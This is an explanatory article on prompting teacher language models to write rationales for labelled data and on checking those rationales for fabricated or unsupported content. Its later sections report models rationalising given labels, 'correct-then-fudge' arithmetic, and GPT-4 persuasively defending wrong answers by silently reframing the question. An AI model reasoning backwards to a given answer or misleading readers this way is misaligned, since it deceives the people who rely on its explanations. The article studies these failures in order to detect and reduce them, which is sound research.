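# Generating training rationales with language models, and checking them for unsupported content

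## What explanation data is and what counts as unsupported content

Explanation data is a dataset in which each entry has an input, the answer recorded as correct for it, and a short text giving the reason for that answer. The input and answer together are called a labelled example, and the text is called a rationale or explanation. Many datasets contain only labelled examples, so researchers prompt a large language model (the teacher) to write the missing rationales, then use the resulting data to train another, usually smaller, model (the student). The training is normally fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset.

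A language model can give a fluent but invented reason for a correct answer. Unsupported content is any statement in a rationale that neither the input nor the permitted background knowledge supports. A dataset's defect rate is the share of its rationales that contain unsupported content.

Free text leaves room for unsupported statements. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and separates free text from highlights, which are words picked out of the input. In one of its examples, a dog is running on a race track in the first sentence and around his yard in the second, and the label is "contradiction". The explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Highlights cannot supply that fact because it is in neither sentence. A writer using free text can add it, but can also add something made up. The same is true of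 a chain of thought, a rationale written as steps that lead to an answer.

### From crowdworkers to teacher models

People wrote the early rationales. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI*, the largest free-text collection in that review, by paying crowdworkers to explain about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair had a label recording whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The workers saw the label and had to highlight the words that mattered, then write an explanation using at least half of them. A browser check blocked explanations that were shorter than three tokens or copied from the input. The researchers also searched for explanations that only inserted the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", and had 11% of the dataset rewritten. The error rate in their hand-graded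 sample of 1,000 explanations was still 9.62% overall and 19.55% on the entailment pairs.

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) had fewer controls. In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed workers a multiple-choice question with the correct choice marked, asked why that choice was the most appropriate, and collected one explanation per question. Wiegreffe and Marasović found "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" given as the explanation for 529 different questions, probably by a single annotator. They also point out that a worker who doubts the label still has to explain it, and may produce little more than a guess.

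Human rationales were expensive and of uneven quality. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) instead gave GPT-3 some worked examples, then a new question with its correct answer, and had it write the explanation. Crowdworkers compared its explanations with human ones from two datasets, CoS-E and e-SNLI. They preferred GPT-3 to CoS-E in 44.8% of comparisons and CoS-E in 20.3%, but preferred e-SNLI to GPT-3 by 63.6% to 24.8%. When the researchers put their own carefully written explanations in the prompt, crowdworkers preferred GPT-3 to CoS-E by 78.9% to 7.2%, and e-SNLI's lead over GPT-3 narrowed to 49.6% to 40.7%. When the prompt contained CoS-E explanations, GPT-3 also reproduced that dataset's line about rivers and valleys.

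CoS-E's explanations are easy to improve on, though. The three raters unanimously accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions and 31.5% for the sentence pairs. The explanations were grammatical and mostly factual, but weak at adding information and supporting the label. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current teacher would perform. Models still write the explanations, and people or software still judge them.

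More recently, in *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect fabricated statements in chatbot answers and explain its verdicts. Two of their labelled datasets had no explanations, so they had Llama3 70B write them. They then applied a label-agreement filter, keeping only the explanations whose verdict matched the recorded label (93.7% of them), and fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on the result. *TLRD* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason over tables, uses a similar filter. If the teacher's prediction does not match the label, the method discards the output and the teacher tries again.

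### Training for answers and training for readers

Some researchers want rationales only because they help a student get the answer right. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, explain why they might. Take a question about how much more carpet a room of 11 by 15 feet needs when its owner already has 16 square feet. The label is just the expression (11 × 15) − 16. A rationale adds that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to pick up. Their student learns two tasks from the same input, predicting the label and writing the rationale, by minimising

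$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

where each term measures the student's error on one task and λ sets how much the rationale counts. After training, the student can give a label without writing any rationale. A student of 220 million parameters trained this way on 12.5% of e-SNLI beat the same model fine-tuned on all of it with labels alone.

Other researchers want the student's explanations themselves, because people will read them. HuDEx is partly of this kind, and so is the recommendation system in *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025), whose student explains to users why they might like an item. Its teacher frequently fabricated reasons, in one case falsely connecting "Back to the Future" with "The Wizard of Oz". That explanation was faulty even if the film was a good recommendation.

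These aims call for different standards, and there is some direct evidence that the standards diverge. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) had two versions of GPT-2 write explanations for commonsense questions and passed them to a classifier that chose the answer. Human raters found a valid line of reasoning in 28.5% of one version's explanations and 10.7% of the other's. Yet classifiers fine-tuned on the two sets performed about equally well, with 46.0% and 46.8% accuracy, compared with 33.8% without explanations. These numbers may not carry over to the student of Hsieh and colleagues, because the models were small and the classifier read the explanations as input, whereas the student learns to write them. The study does show that human ratings of a rationale can differ from its usefulness to a model. A project that only needs correct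 answers can evaluate the student by its accuracy alone. If the explanations are meant for readers, the project has to check the text, even if it also wants correct answers, as HuDEx does.

### An illustrative dataset and the bridge item

For concreteness, take an invented dataset of 40,000 pairs, each made of a short passage and a claim. The label is "supported" if the passage backs the claim and "not supported" if it does not. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong, which makes 800 items. (All figures for this dataset are illustrative.)

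No sound rationale exists for the recorded labels of those 800 items, because if every statement had backing and every step were valid, the label would be right. A teacher that defends all 40,000 labels therefore has a defect rate of at least 2%, even if it makes no mistakes of its own. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) point out that people do defend wrong labels. When they checked 200 GPT-4 answers, 137 contained explanations, and in no case did two of the three raters call the explanation misleading. But GPT-4 had chosen those answers itself, so the check did not test how it justifies a wrong answer it is given.

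A rationale can reach the correct label and still contain fabricated content. Suppose the passage is "The bridge closed for repairs in 2014" and the claim is "The bridge closed in 2014 because of flood damage." The correct label is "not supported". A sound rationale is "The passage gives no cause for the repairs, so it does not support the claim about flood damage." A fabricated one is "The bridge closed for repainting, not because of flood damage." A label-agreement filter keeps both because both reach the correct label.

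### Kinds of fault

Repainting is one way for a rationale to go wrong. The table gives five, all of which end at the correct label.

| Fault | Example for the bridge item |
|---|---|
| Contradicting the input | "The bridge stayed open throughout 2014, so flood damage cannot have closed it." |
| Adding a fact absent from the input | "The bridge closed for repainting, not because of flood damage." |
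| False background knowledge | "Floodwater cannot damage a bridge, so the claim has no support." |
| Invalid step | "The passage mentions no flood, so no flood happened, and the claim is not supported." |
| Empty restatement of the label | "The claim is not supported because the passage does not support it." |

The distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it comes from research on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as a span of text that the input document does not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not there. In their study of 500 BBC articles, more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination.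 Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were false.

Classifying invalid steps and restatements takes a wider scheme than summaries need, because a rationale is an argument and a summary usually is not. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria in use into groundedness (does the step agree with the input?), validity (is the step free of error?), coherence (have earlier steps supplied what this one needs?) and utility (does the step help towards the answer?). A step can fail several of these at once, and some scoring schemes merge them. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, has a single five-point factuality scale that deducts points for invented facts, unsupported assumptions and contradictions of the problem. A merged score is fine for ranking rationales but less useful for working out what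 to fix.

True additions are hard to judge. One summariser correctly dated an election to 2016 although the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are accurate and improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus. Alansari and Luqman (2025) give a similar example in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, where an answer correctly names the author of "Pride and Prejudice" and then adds the year she finished the manuscript. They class the year as an extrinsic hallucination even though it may be accurate.

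A stricter rule makes sense for passage-claim pairs, because the label is about what the passage supports. If the bridge really did close for repainting, the fabricated rationale would be true but still unsupported, because nobody could learn it from the passage. A student model trained on many such rationales would learn to state causes that the passage doesn't give. A workable rule permits general knowledge that an ordinary reader shares, such as "Bridges need repairs for many reasons besides floods", and excludes particular facts about this bridge that aren't in the passage. Reasonable people will draw the line in slightly different places, so whoever builds the dataset should write the rule down before anyone starts counting unsupported content.

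An empty restatement is also a fault, but it contains nothing unsupported, so it should be counted separately from the defect rate. Published error rates sometimes combine the two kinds of fault. For example, the 9.62% error rate for e-SNLI covers uninformative templates and incomplete arguments as well as false statements.

### Correct, supported, plausible, faithful

A reviewer can check four things about the bridge rationale: whether the label is correct, whether the passage and permitted background knowledge support what the rationale states, whether a reader would find it plausible, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. To find fabricated content, the reviewer needs to check support. A rationale can have any of the other three properties and still lack support, though they are tempting substitutes, partly because some are easier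 to measure.

A bad argument can easily reach a correct label, and with two labels to choose from it does so half the time by luck. Camburu and colleagues trained models that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which makes the task impossible to do properly. On 100 test items, the label model got 66 right by exploiting telltale words, while the explanation model scored 6.83. The problem persists on harder tasks. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics on which up to 51.8% of correct answers had invalid reasoning behind them.

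*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right. The repainting story may well be more plausible than the sound rationale, because it names a cause, which people tend to want from an explanation, while "the passage gives no cause" sounds like a failure to answer. Only readers who go back to the passage will notice that it doesn't give the cause the story names.

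"Faithful" is the most confusing term, partly because it has two meanings. In work on summaries, including that of Maynez and colleagues, a faithful text sticks to its source, while in work on interpreting models it matches the model's own reasoning. It is clearer to call the first kind "supported" and keep "faithful" for the second. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) suggest testing for faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. They also stress that a faithful line of reasoning can be wrong. If a teacher really relied on a false memory of repainting, the fabricated rationale is faithful. If it instead answered "not supported" because claims containing "because of" usually have that label, and then wrote the sound rationale, that rationale is supported but unfaithful.

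Plausibility and faithfulness do sometimes occur together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation on two datasets between plausibility, as scored by GPT-4o, and a measure of faithfulness, but warns that the sample is small. Faithfulness is hard to establish, however, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly. They rely on proxies whose results vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

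Someone building explanation data can mostly ignore whether a rationale reflects how the teacher reached its answer. The student receives the teacher's text but not the computation behind it, so a well-supported rationale is usable training material even if the teacher took a shortcut. Whether the student's own explanations reflect how the student reaches its answers is a separate question, which inspecting the teacher's rationales cannot answer.

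## Prompting a model to write a rationale for each labelled example

Most of the decisions in generating rationales come before the first call to the teacher model. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) describe one large run in *The COT COLLECTION* in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They added 1.84 million rationales to existing labelled examples across 1,060 tasks, when most researchers who trained on rationales relied on the same nine public datasets. Their teacher model, OpenAI's Codex, is now obsolete, but the procedure has changed less than the models have.

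### Source data and demonstrations

Kim and colleagues started from the Flan Collection, a pool of 1,836 language tasks. A task here is one prompt wording applied to one dataset, so there are fewer datasets than tasks. They removed duplicates, datasets that weren't public, and datasets whose inputs and outputs didn't match. They also removed tasks with long answers, because a rationale and its answer together had to fit in 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

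After some preliminary experiments, the researchers also dropped all tasks in sentiment analysis, sentence completion, word disambiguation, and coreference resolution (working out what a word such as "it" refers to). Codex's rationales for these were very short and uninformative, and the researchers wanted to avoid harming the student's performance on other tasks. If a review reads "I loved this film" and the label is "positive", there isn't much to explain, and a teacher that has to write three sentences will probably restate the label or make something up. Similarly, items in the invented claims dataset would need a one-line rationale or none when the claim repeats its passage almost word for word.

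Some labels don't follow from the input. *TLRD* was tested on tables that include loan applications, labelled by whether the applicant defaulted. The paper reports that almost identical rows, with similarity scores as high as 0.99, can have different labels. Any reason the teacher gives for one such label would apply about equally well to the row with the opposite label.

The next step is to write demonstrations, the worked examples that go at the top of the prompt. Writing a set for each of 1,060 tasks was infeasible, so Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into 26 groups by format, such as multiple-choice questions or dialogue, and gave each group one set of six to eight demonstrations. Three of the researchers worked on 136 sampled examples. For each example, two of them each wrote a rationale and the third chose the better one.

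The demonstrations are worth writing carefully, because a teacher model copies them, as GPT-3 did with the CoS-E line about rivers and valleys. A mistake in one demonstration can spread to thousands of rationales. For the claims dataset, at least one demonstration should have a rationale that simply points out what the passage leaves out. If every demonstration names a cause, the teacher may well supply a cause for the bridge closure too.

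### Showing or hiding the label

A label-visible prompt for the bridge item could read as follows, with the demonstrations placed above it.

> Passage: The bridge closed for repairs in 2014.
>
> Claim: The bridge closed in 2014 because of flood damage.
>
> Correct label: not supported
>
> Explain in at most three sentences why this label is correct. Use only the passage and general knowledge that an ordinary reader has. Do not state any other facts about this bridge. Do not refer to these instructions. If the label looks wrong, write "cannot explain" and stop.

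A label-blind prompt leaves the label out and asks for a decision.

> Passage: The bridge closed for repairs in 2014.
>
> Claim: The bridge closed in 2014 because of flood damage.
>
> Does the passage support the claim? Reason in at most three sentences, using only the passage and common knowledge. Do not state any other facts about this bridge. Then write "supported" or "not supported" on a new line.

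A label-agreement filter then checks the last line of the label-blind output. If x is the input, y is the label and r is the rationale, the label-blind prompt samples from p(r | x) and the label-visible prompt samples from p(r | x, y).

Kim and colleagues used label-visible generation. Each demonstration gave the question, then the answer, then the rationale, and they found in preliminary experiments that putting the answer before the rationale was crucial for quality. They conjecture that the teacher can concentrate on explaining because it no longer has to solve the task. Even so, Codex often failed to write good rationales for arithmetic. The student's training data put the rationale before the answer, because the student has to reach the answer itself.

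Showing the teacher model the label yields a rationale for nearly every item, including those it would have got wrong, but it also encourages post-hoc justification of whatever label is given. Allowing the answer "cannot explain" gives the teacher an alternative to justifying the 800 wrong labels in the invented dataset, though only a trial run can show how often it will give that answer.

Hiding the label doesn't guarantee that the reasoning comes before the answer. *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) collected explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4 without showing them the recorded answers, using 16 general instructions to vary the style of the responses. Two of these instructions required the model to give the correct answer to a multiple-choice question first and then explain why the others were wrong, so a model following them chose its answer before writing any explanation.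 One of the two also suggested that the model might need additional knowledge. That is reasonable for exam questions but wrong for the claims dataset, where the prompt has to exclude outside facts about the bridge.

### Sampling and parsing

A teacher can write many different rationales for the same prompt. The temperature setting controls how much they vary, with low values favouring the most likely wording. Kim and colleagues generated five rationales per example and then filtered them. Sampling more rationales raises the chance of getting a usable one, but with label-blind generation it also raises the chance of reaching the right label by luck. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried higher temperatures to get more training data, but the resulting students were worse because more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning.

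The output then has to be split into a rationale and a label, which is easier if the prompt fixes the format. *TLRD* requires the last line to be "Prediction is" followed by the value, with nothing after it. Codex often continued into computer code after finishing a rationale, so Kim and colleagues listed character sequences that typically begin code and used the list to filter the output. The number of items that fail at this stage and their labels are worth recording, because if long passages or "not supported" items fail more often, they will make up a smaller share of the finished dataset than of the original.

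### The STaR loop

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) combines the two kinds of prompt, using the same model as teacher and student. The loop runs as follows.

1. Take a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with correct answers, and a small set of questions with written rationales (ten, for example).
2. With the small set in the prompt, have the current model write a rationale and an answer for every question in the dataset.
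3. Keep the rationales that end at the correct answer.
4. For each question the model got wrong, prompt it again with the correct answer marked. Keep the new rationale if it ends at that answer.
5. Delete the mark from the kept examples, so that the training data look as if the model had worked without help.
6. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept in steps 3 and 4.
7. Return to step 2 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

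Zelikman and colleagues added step 4 because a model that trains only on its successes eventually stops solving new problems. They tested the loop with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on CommonsenseQA, which consists of five-way multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy. The loop gave 68.8% without step 4 and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger. On grade-school mathematics, step 4 made little difference: accuracy was 10.7% with it and 10.1% without. There it supplied rationales for only 1.2% of the training questions.

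The researchers also relate the loop to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Steps 2 and 3 approximate training on the gradient

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where the hats mark what the model wrote, and the term **1**(ŷ = y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learns to write the whole of r̂, but the reward depends only on ŷ. An invented step costs nothing if the answer comes out right.

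This does limited harm in arithmetic, because a wrong step nearly always produces a wrong sum. But a guess on a five-way question is right about 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks with two possible answers yield many poor rationales. The claims dataset has two possible answers. They also describe typical failures: rationales that stayed on topic without arguing for the answer, rationales that claimed the question implied the answer without explaining why, and rationales that made a claim about a particular person when only a general claim was justified. For example, the model wrote that the king feels safe in his castle instead of writing that castles are places where kings feel safe.

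Step 4 also asks the teacher to justify a disproportionate share of the wrong labels, because it applies whenever the teacher disagrees with the recorded label. Suppose the teacher finds the true label for 92% of the 40,000 claims, whether or not the recorded label is correct (again, an illustrative figure). It then disagrees with the recorded label on 3,136 of the 39,200 correctly labelled claims and on 736 of the 800 mislabelled ones. Wrong labels make up 19% of these 3,872 disagreements, compared with 2% of the dataset.

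Alibaba's Yuvion team describes a way round this in *Yuvion VL* (2026), which covers models that screen images and text for harmful content. The team prompts the teacher to "reverse-derive" reasoning steps from the question and the reference answer. If the reasoning still reaches a different conclusion, a second model attempts the item. When both models disagree with the recorded answer, a person reviews the label. When the two models disagree with each other, the pipeline generates new rationales under different sampling settings. On the figures above, people would review at most 3,872 labels instead of 40,000 and would find most of the wrong ones among them. This depends on the models contradicting answers they have seen, a weakness that a label-blind first pass avoids.

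### Filters and scores in the CoT Collection

Kim and colleagues filtered their rationales by matching strings. They discarded any rationale that did not contain the correct answer, exceeded the length limit, duplicated an earlier rationale or repeated its own sentences. They acknowledge that a rationale can be acceptable without containing the answer. For example, the sound rationale for the bridge item ends "so it does not support the claim about flood damage". A search for the exact label "not supported" would reject this rationale but accept the repainting story if the story ended with the label.

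They measured quality with ROSCOE, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning that need no reference rationale. They compared the Codex rationales with the human rationales they had written for the prompts, and the Codex rationales scored higher on 7 of the 13 measures. The table shows five of the 13, and higher scores are better.

| ROSCOE score | Human rationales | CoT Collection |
|---|---|---|
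| Faithfulness to the input | 0.8836 | 0.8914 |
| Informativeness of the whole rationale | 0.2295 | 0.2797 |
| Coherence between steps | 0.7763 | 0.7813 |
| Predictability of the whole text (perplexity) | 0.0475 | 0.0255 |
| Grammar | 0.8883 | 0.8721 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their rationales are faithful, informative and logical, even compared with human ones. That conclusion is too strong in the terms used here. ROSCOE's faithfulness score uses numerical representations of the text to measure how close the steps are in meaning to the input. The step "The bridge closed for repainting" would probably score well against the input "The bridge closed for repairs", because the two are very close in meaning. None of the 13 scores checks a stated fact against a source.

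A sample that the researchers printed shows that a rationale containing an error can get through. The question asks what a triple loop is, and the correct option is D, three loops in the air. The rationale defines the manoeuvre properly but then concludes, "Since this is what A means, D should be chosen as the correct answer," even though option A was "None of the above choices".

Fine-tuning Flan-T5 on the data raised its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks, with the model writing a rationale before each answer. Accuracy rose from 34.06% to 38.40% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.57% to 42.20% for the 11-billion-parameter model.

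### GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated rationales for training a guard model, which reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's response and decides whether each is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. Existing training sets had human labels for these decisions but no reasoning. The researchers gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the true labels, and had it write the reasoning that leads to those labels. They told it to think step by step, make each step as small as possible, keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion and follow a set format.

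The result was 460,659 reasoning steps for 127,544 examples, an average of 3.6 each. Three of the four source datasets kept all their examples, but ToxicChat shrank from 5,082 to 2,801. Training on the reasoning instead of labels alone raised a 1-billion-parameter student model's average F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 74.71 to 81.01.

Liu and colleagues report no human or automated check of the synthesised steps. They instruct the model to keep its reasoning and conclusion consistent, but a model can do that with invented reasons. Their three human annotators instead relabelled benchmark items on which the trained model disagreed with the original label, and could see the model's prediction and explanation while doing so. Their agreement rate was 93.8%, and the corrected labels raised the largest model's average F1 from 84.09 to 90.98. Some of the original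 labels were surely wrong, but a persuasive explanation can sway an annotator, and the annotators only looked at items where a correction would help the model's score. The researchers call this a crude proxy for explainability.

### Tying the rationale to evidence

The easiest way to tie a rationale to evidence is to prompt the teacher to quote the exact words of the passage that the rationale relies on, then use software to check that those words occur there. Crowdworkers for e-SNLI similarly had to use the words they had highlighted. For the bridge item, the teacher could quote "closed for repairs in 2014", but the passage has no words about repainting to quote.

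A teacher model can quote the passage accurately but misinterpret it, as in "closed for repairs, meaning repainting". A quote also can't show that something is missing from the passage, which is often the reason for a "not supported" label. For those items, the prompt can also ask which part of the claim lacks support, here "because of flood damage".

If the input doesn't contain enough information to explain the label, the pipeline can retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. *Yuvion VL* does this for content moderation. One model describes the image, the system retrieves the relevant policies and regulations, and the rationale must explain the decision using those rules. Without the retrieved text, the teacher model would have to recall the rules from memory and might invent one.

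Another source of evidence is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Given a question and its answer, software can look for a path of links connecting the two, and the teacher writes out that path as reasoning. *MedReason* (2025) uses knowledge graphs to elicit factual reasoning steps in medicine. *Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses its graph only to produce training data, and fine-tuning then teaches the student the graph-based reasoning. A path guarantees at most that each link is in the graph, which may be wrong, and the teacher can still add sentences of its own.

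*TLRD* supplies the most evidence of these methods. For each row of a table, the teacher receives the correct label, statistics for every class in the dataset, and 16 similar rows balanced across the labels. It has to write its explanation in three parts followed by a resolution:

- The first part uses only the row itself and common sense. The prompt forbids dataset statistics here.
- The second compares the row with the statistics and has to quote the numbers.
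- The third draws out patterns from the similar rows, without identifying any of them by number, rank or similarity score.
- The resolution weighs the three parts and explains how it settles any conflict between them.

The prompt mentions the label only at the start, to discourage the teacher from simply rationalising it. Besides the reruns for mismatched labels, the developers looked for unusually long outputs. They found about 1% of the rationales were weak and verbose, and the pipeline now drops such outputs automatically.

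Giving the teacher evidence without the three-part structure was much less reliable. When it could write freely, it produced arguments such as "most similar cases have this label, so this one does too". One student scored 53.1 on predicting incomes when trained on these rationales, 61.4 when trained on ordinary rationales written without the extra evidence, and 65.7 when trained on rationales that used both the evidence and the full structure.

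The human study in *TLRD* was small and did not test whether the explanations were supported. Five annotators with at least a master's-level background in computer science rated how understandable, useful and well structured the student models' explanations were, using 100 items from each of four datasets. On a five-point scale, *TLRD*'s averages ranged from 4.1 to 4.8, against 3.5 to 4.0 for ordinary rationales. A fluent fabrication could score well on all three criteria. In a separate automatic check, which is more relevant here, only 15 of the 69,073 numbers that the student models cited were wrong.

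That last figure is impressive because the students receive only the row when they answer and have to recall the statistics from training. This can work for a table because the statistics are the same for every row. It would fail for the claims dataset, where each item needs different facts. Suppose the teacher retrieves a news report that the bridge closed for repainting and cites it in the rationale. The statement now has a source, but the student doesn't see it. Evidence specific to one item should therefore either go into the student's input as well or stay out of the rationale.

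### Choosing a teacher

A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't always produce a better student. *TLRD* compared several teachers on predicting people's occupations from their dating profiles. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 56.3 with GPT-OSS-20B as its teacher and 54.4 with the much stronger GPT-5.2. Very weak teachers are riskier. On the loan data, a Llama model that learned from its own rationales scored 9.7, compared with 24.3 when GPT-OSS-20B was the teacher. These scores measure only the students' predictions, so finding out which teacher invented the least would require reading each teacher's output.

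In 2023 Mukherjee and colleagues collected 5 million responses from ChatGPT but only 1 million from GPT-4, partly because of price. ChatGPT cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. They also expected a small student model to learn more easily from a weaker teacher first.

If each of the 40,000 claims needs a 600-token prompt, mostly demonstrations, and a 150-token response, one rationale per claim would cost $60 from ChatGPT and $1,080 from GPT-4 at those prices. Five per claim would cost $300 and $5,400. Prices have since changed. GPT-4 then allowed 10,000 tokens a minute per endpoint, so a single pass would have taken 50 hours.

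The teacher model may also refuse to process safety data. When Liu and colleagues tested two models as guard models, GPT-4o refused 36.81% of their requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 45.92%. Refusals are unlikely to be random, so a dataset built from the remaining answers may lack the most harmful examples.

Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and a provider may return that reasoning in full, return only a summary, or hide it. This hardly matters for label-visible generation, where the prompt asks for the rationale as part of the answer, but it matters more for training a student on the teacher's own chain of thought. A summary is newly generated text, so it can omit the step that determined the answer or add one that never occurred. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because whoever runs them can see all the text they generate.

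Commercial providers' terms of use commonly restrict using outputs to develop competing models, and whether a small in-house claim checker counts as competing depends on the wording. Models with downloadable weights have licences too, and conditions on the model a student starts from carry over to the student. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose student was based on Meta's LLaMA, planned to release only the difference between its weights and LLaMA's to comply with LLaMA's release policy. Terms change, so developers should read the current version before generating any data and keep a dated copy with the dataset.

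## What showing the correct label does to the rationale

A teacher model given the correct label y generates the rationale r from p(r | x, y), but the student gets only the input x and must generate it from p(r | x). If the two distributions differ much, the student learns to write text that depends on information it won't have.

Some difference is harmless. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

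so knowing the label should only raise the share of rationales that lead to it. A label-agreement filter does the same thing: sampling blind and keeping the rationales that end at y yields exactly the distribution on the left. If a prompted model obeyed the formula, showing the label would just be a cheaper way of filtering. But a model that receives a request to explain an answer writes the kind of text that usually follows such a request, and people who have to justify a conclusion tend to argue for it. Arguing backwards from a known answer in this way is called post-hoc rationalisation.

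The repainting story is an argument of this kind, and it makes the label "not supported" look more certain than the sound rationale does. The teacher already has the right label, so inventing a cause can't lead it to a wrong label.

A teacher also justifies a wrong label. If an annotator had mistakenly labeled the bridge claim "supported", a teacher could write, "Bridges often need repairs after floods, so the passage supports the claim." The first half of that sentence is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

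### The arithmetic of wrong labels

If the teacher explains every label it receives, it writes 800 rationales for false conclusions, one for each wrong label in the invented dataset. If it answers "cannot explain" for a quarter of those labels, it writes 600.

If the label is hidden and the teacher finds the true label 92% of the time, as assumed before, it makes a mistake on 64 of the 800 mislabelled items. With only two labels, each of those mistakes matches the wrong label, so the filter keeps all 64 along with 36,064 rationales for correct labels. False conclusions fall from 2% of the data to about 0.2%. The filter also discards the 3,136 correctly labelled items that the teacher got wrong, which are probably among the hardest. The figure of 64 is optimistic, because items that confused the annotators may well confuse the teacher too.

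Repeated sampling can undo much of the gain. With five independent attempts per item, the chance that at least one agrees with a wrong label is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. Keeping any rationale that matches would admit about 273 of the 800, while requiring three of the five attempts to match would admit about 4. One model's attempts at the same item are far from independent, so these numbers are not forecasts, but a majority rule is clearly safer.

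### Experiments with wrong labels

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, come closest to measuring how often models justify a wrong label. They asked four models to explain each of the three possible labels for 500 sentence pairs of the kind used in e-SNLI. The prompt allowed a model to skip any label it couldn't reasonably justify. Two Llama models and the larger of two Qwen models explained an average of 3.00 labels per pair, and the smaller Qwen model explained 2.87. Four human experts, who labelled the same pairs and gave their reasons, together explained an average of 1.76.

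Some pairs are ambiguous enough to have two defensible labels, which is why the human figure is above 1, but ambiguity can't account for a figure of 3.00. Zuo and colleagues found only 17 responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, among about 4,000, that contained an objection, such as that there was no explanation for why the statement was true. When the models later rated their own explanations one at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.85.

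An earlier experiment shows what these justifications look like. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told models to convince an audience that a wrong answer was definitely correct. In one sentence pair, the first sentence describes two boys throwing pebbles into a body of water, and the second reports just that, so the correct label is "entailment". GPT-4 defended "neutral" by saying that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. Without acknowledging the change, it had replaced the question of whether the second sentence follows from the first with whether it is complete. An automatic classifier found this kind of reframing in over 90% of the explanations for sentence pairs.

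Crowdworkers also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how convincing the second-best answer was to each of 500 commonsense questions. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while those of Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by 0.1 or less. The same workers gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. A teacher can evidently defend a wrong label without inventing any facts, so fact-checking won't find all of the 800. The experiment makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because Ajwani and colleagues asked for persuasive explanations and chose wrong answers that were nearly right. They left out cases where the model would have to argue that an entailment was a contradiction, because they found this almost impossible to do logically.

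When a problem has a definite calculation, it is easier to see where a model changes its reasoning to fit a given answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) covers models that are given a student's wrong answer and have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. A common failure is "correct-then-fudge". In one case the model correctly worked out 18, then arbitrarily revised the calculation to get 36. In another it found 10, then subtracted 6 without justification to reach the target of 4. In a commonsense argument, no such change is visible. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares several ways of hinting at an answer and finds that asking a model to explain an answer already filled in for it produced the most motivated reasoning. Models resisted hints more often on algebra problems than on commonsense questions, and the claims dataset is closer to the commonsense questions.

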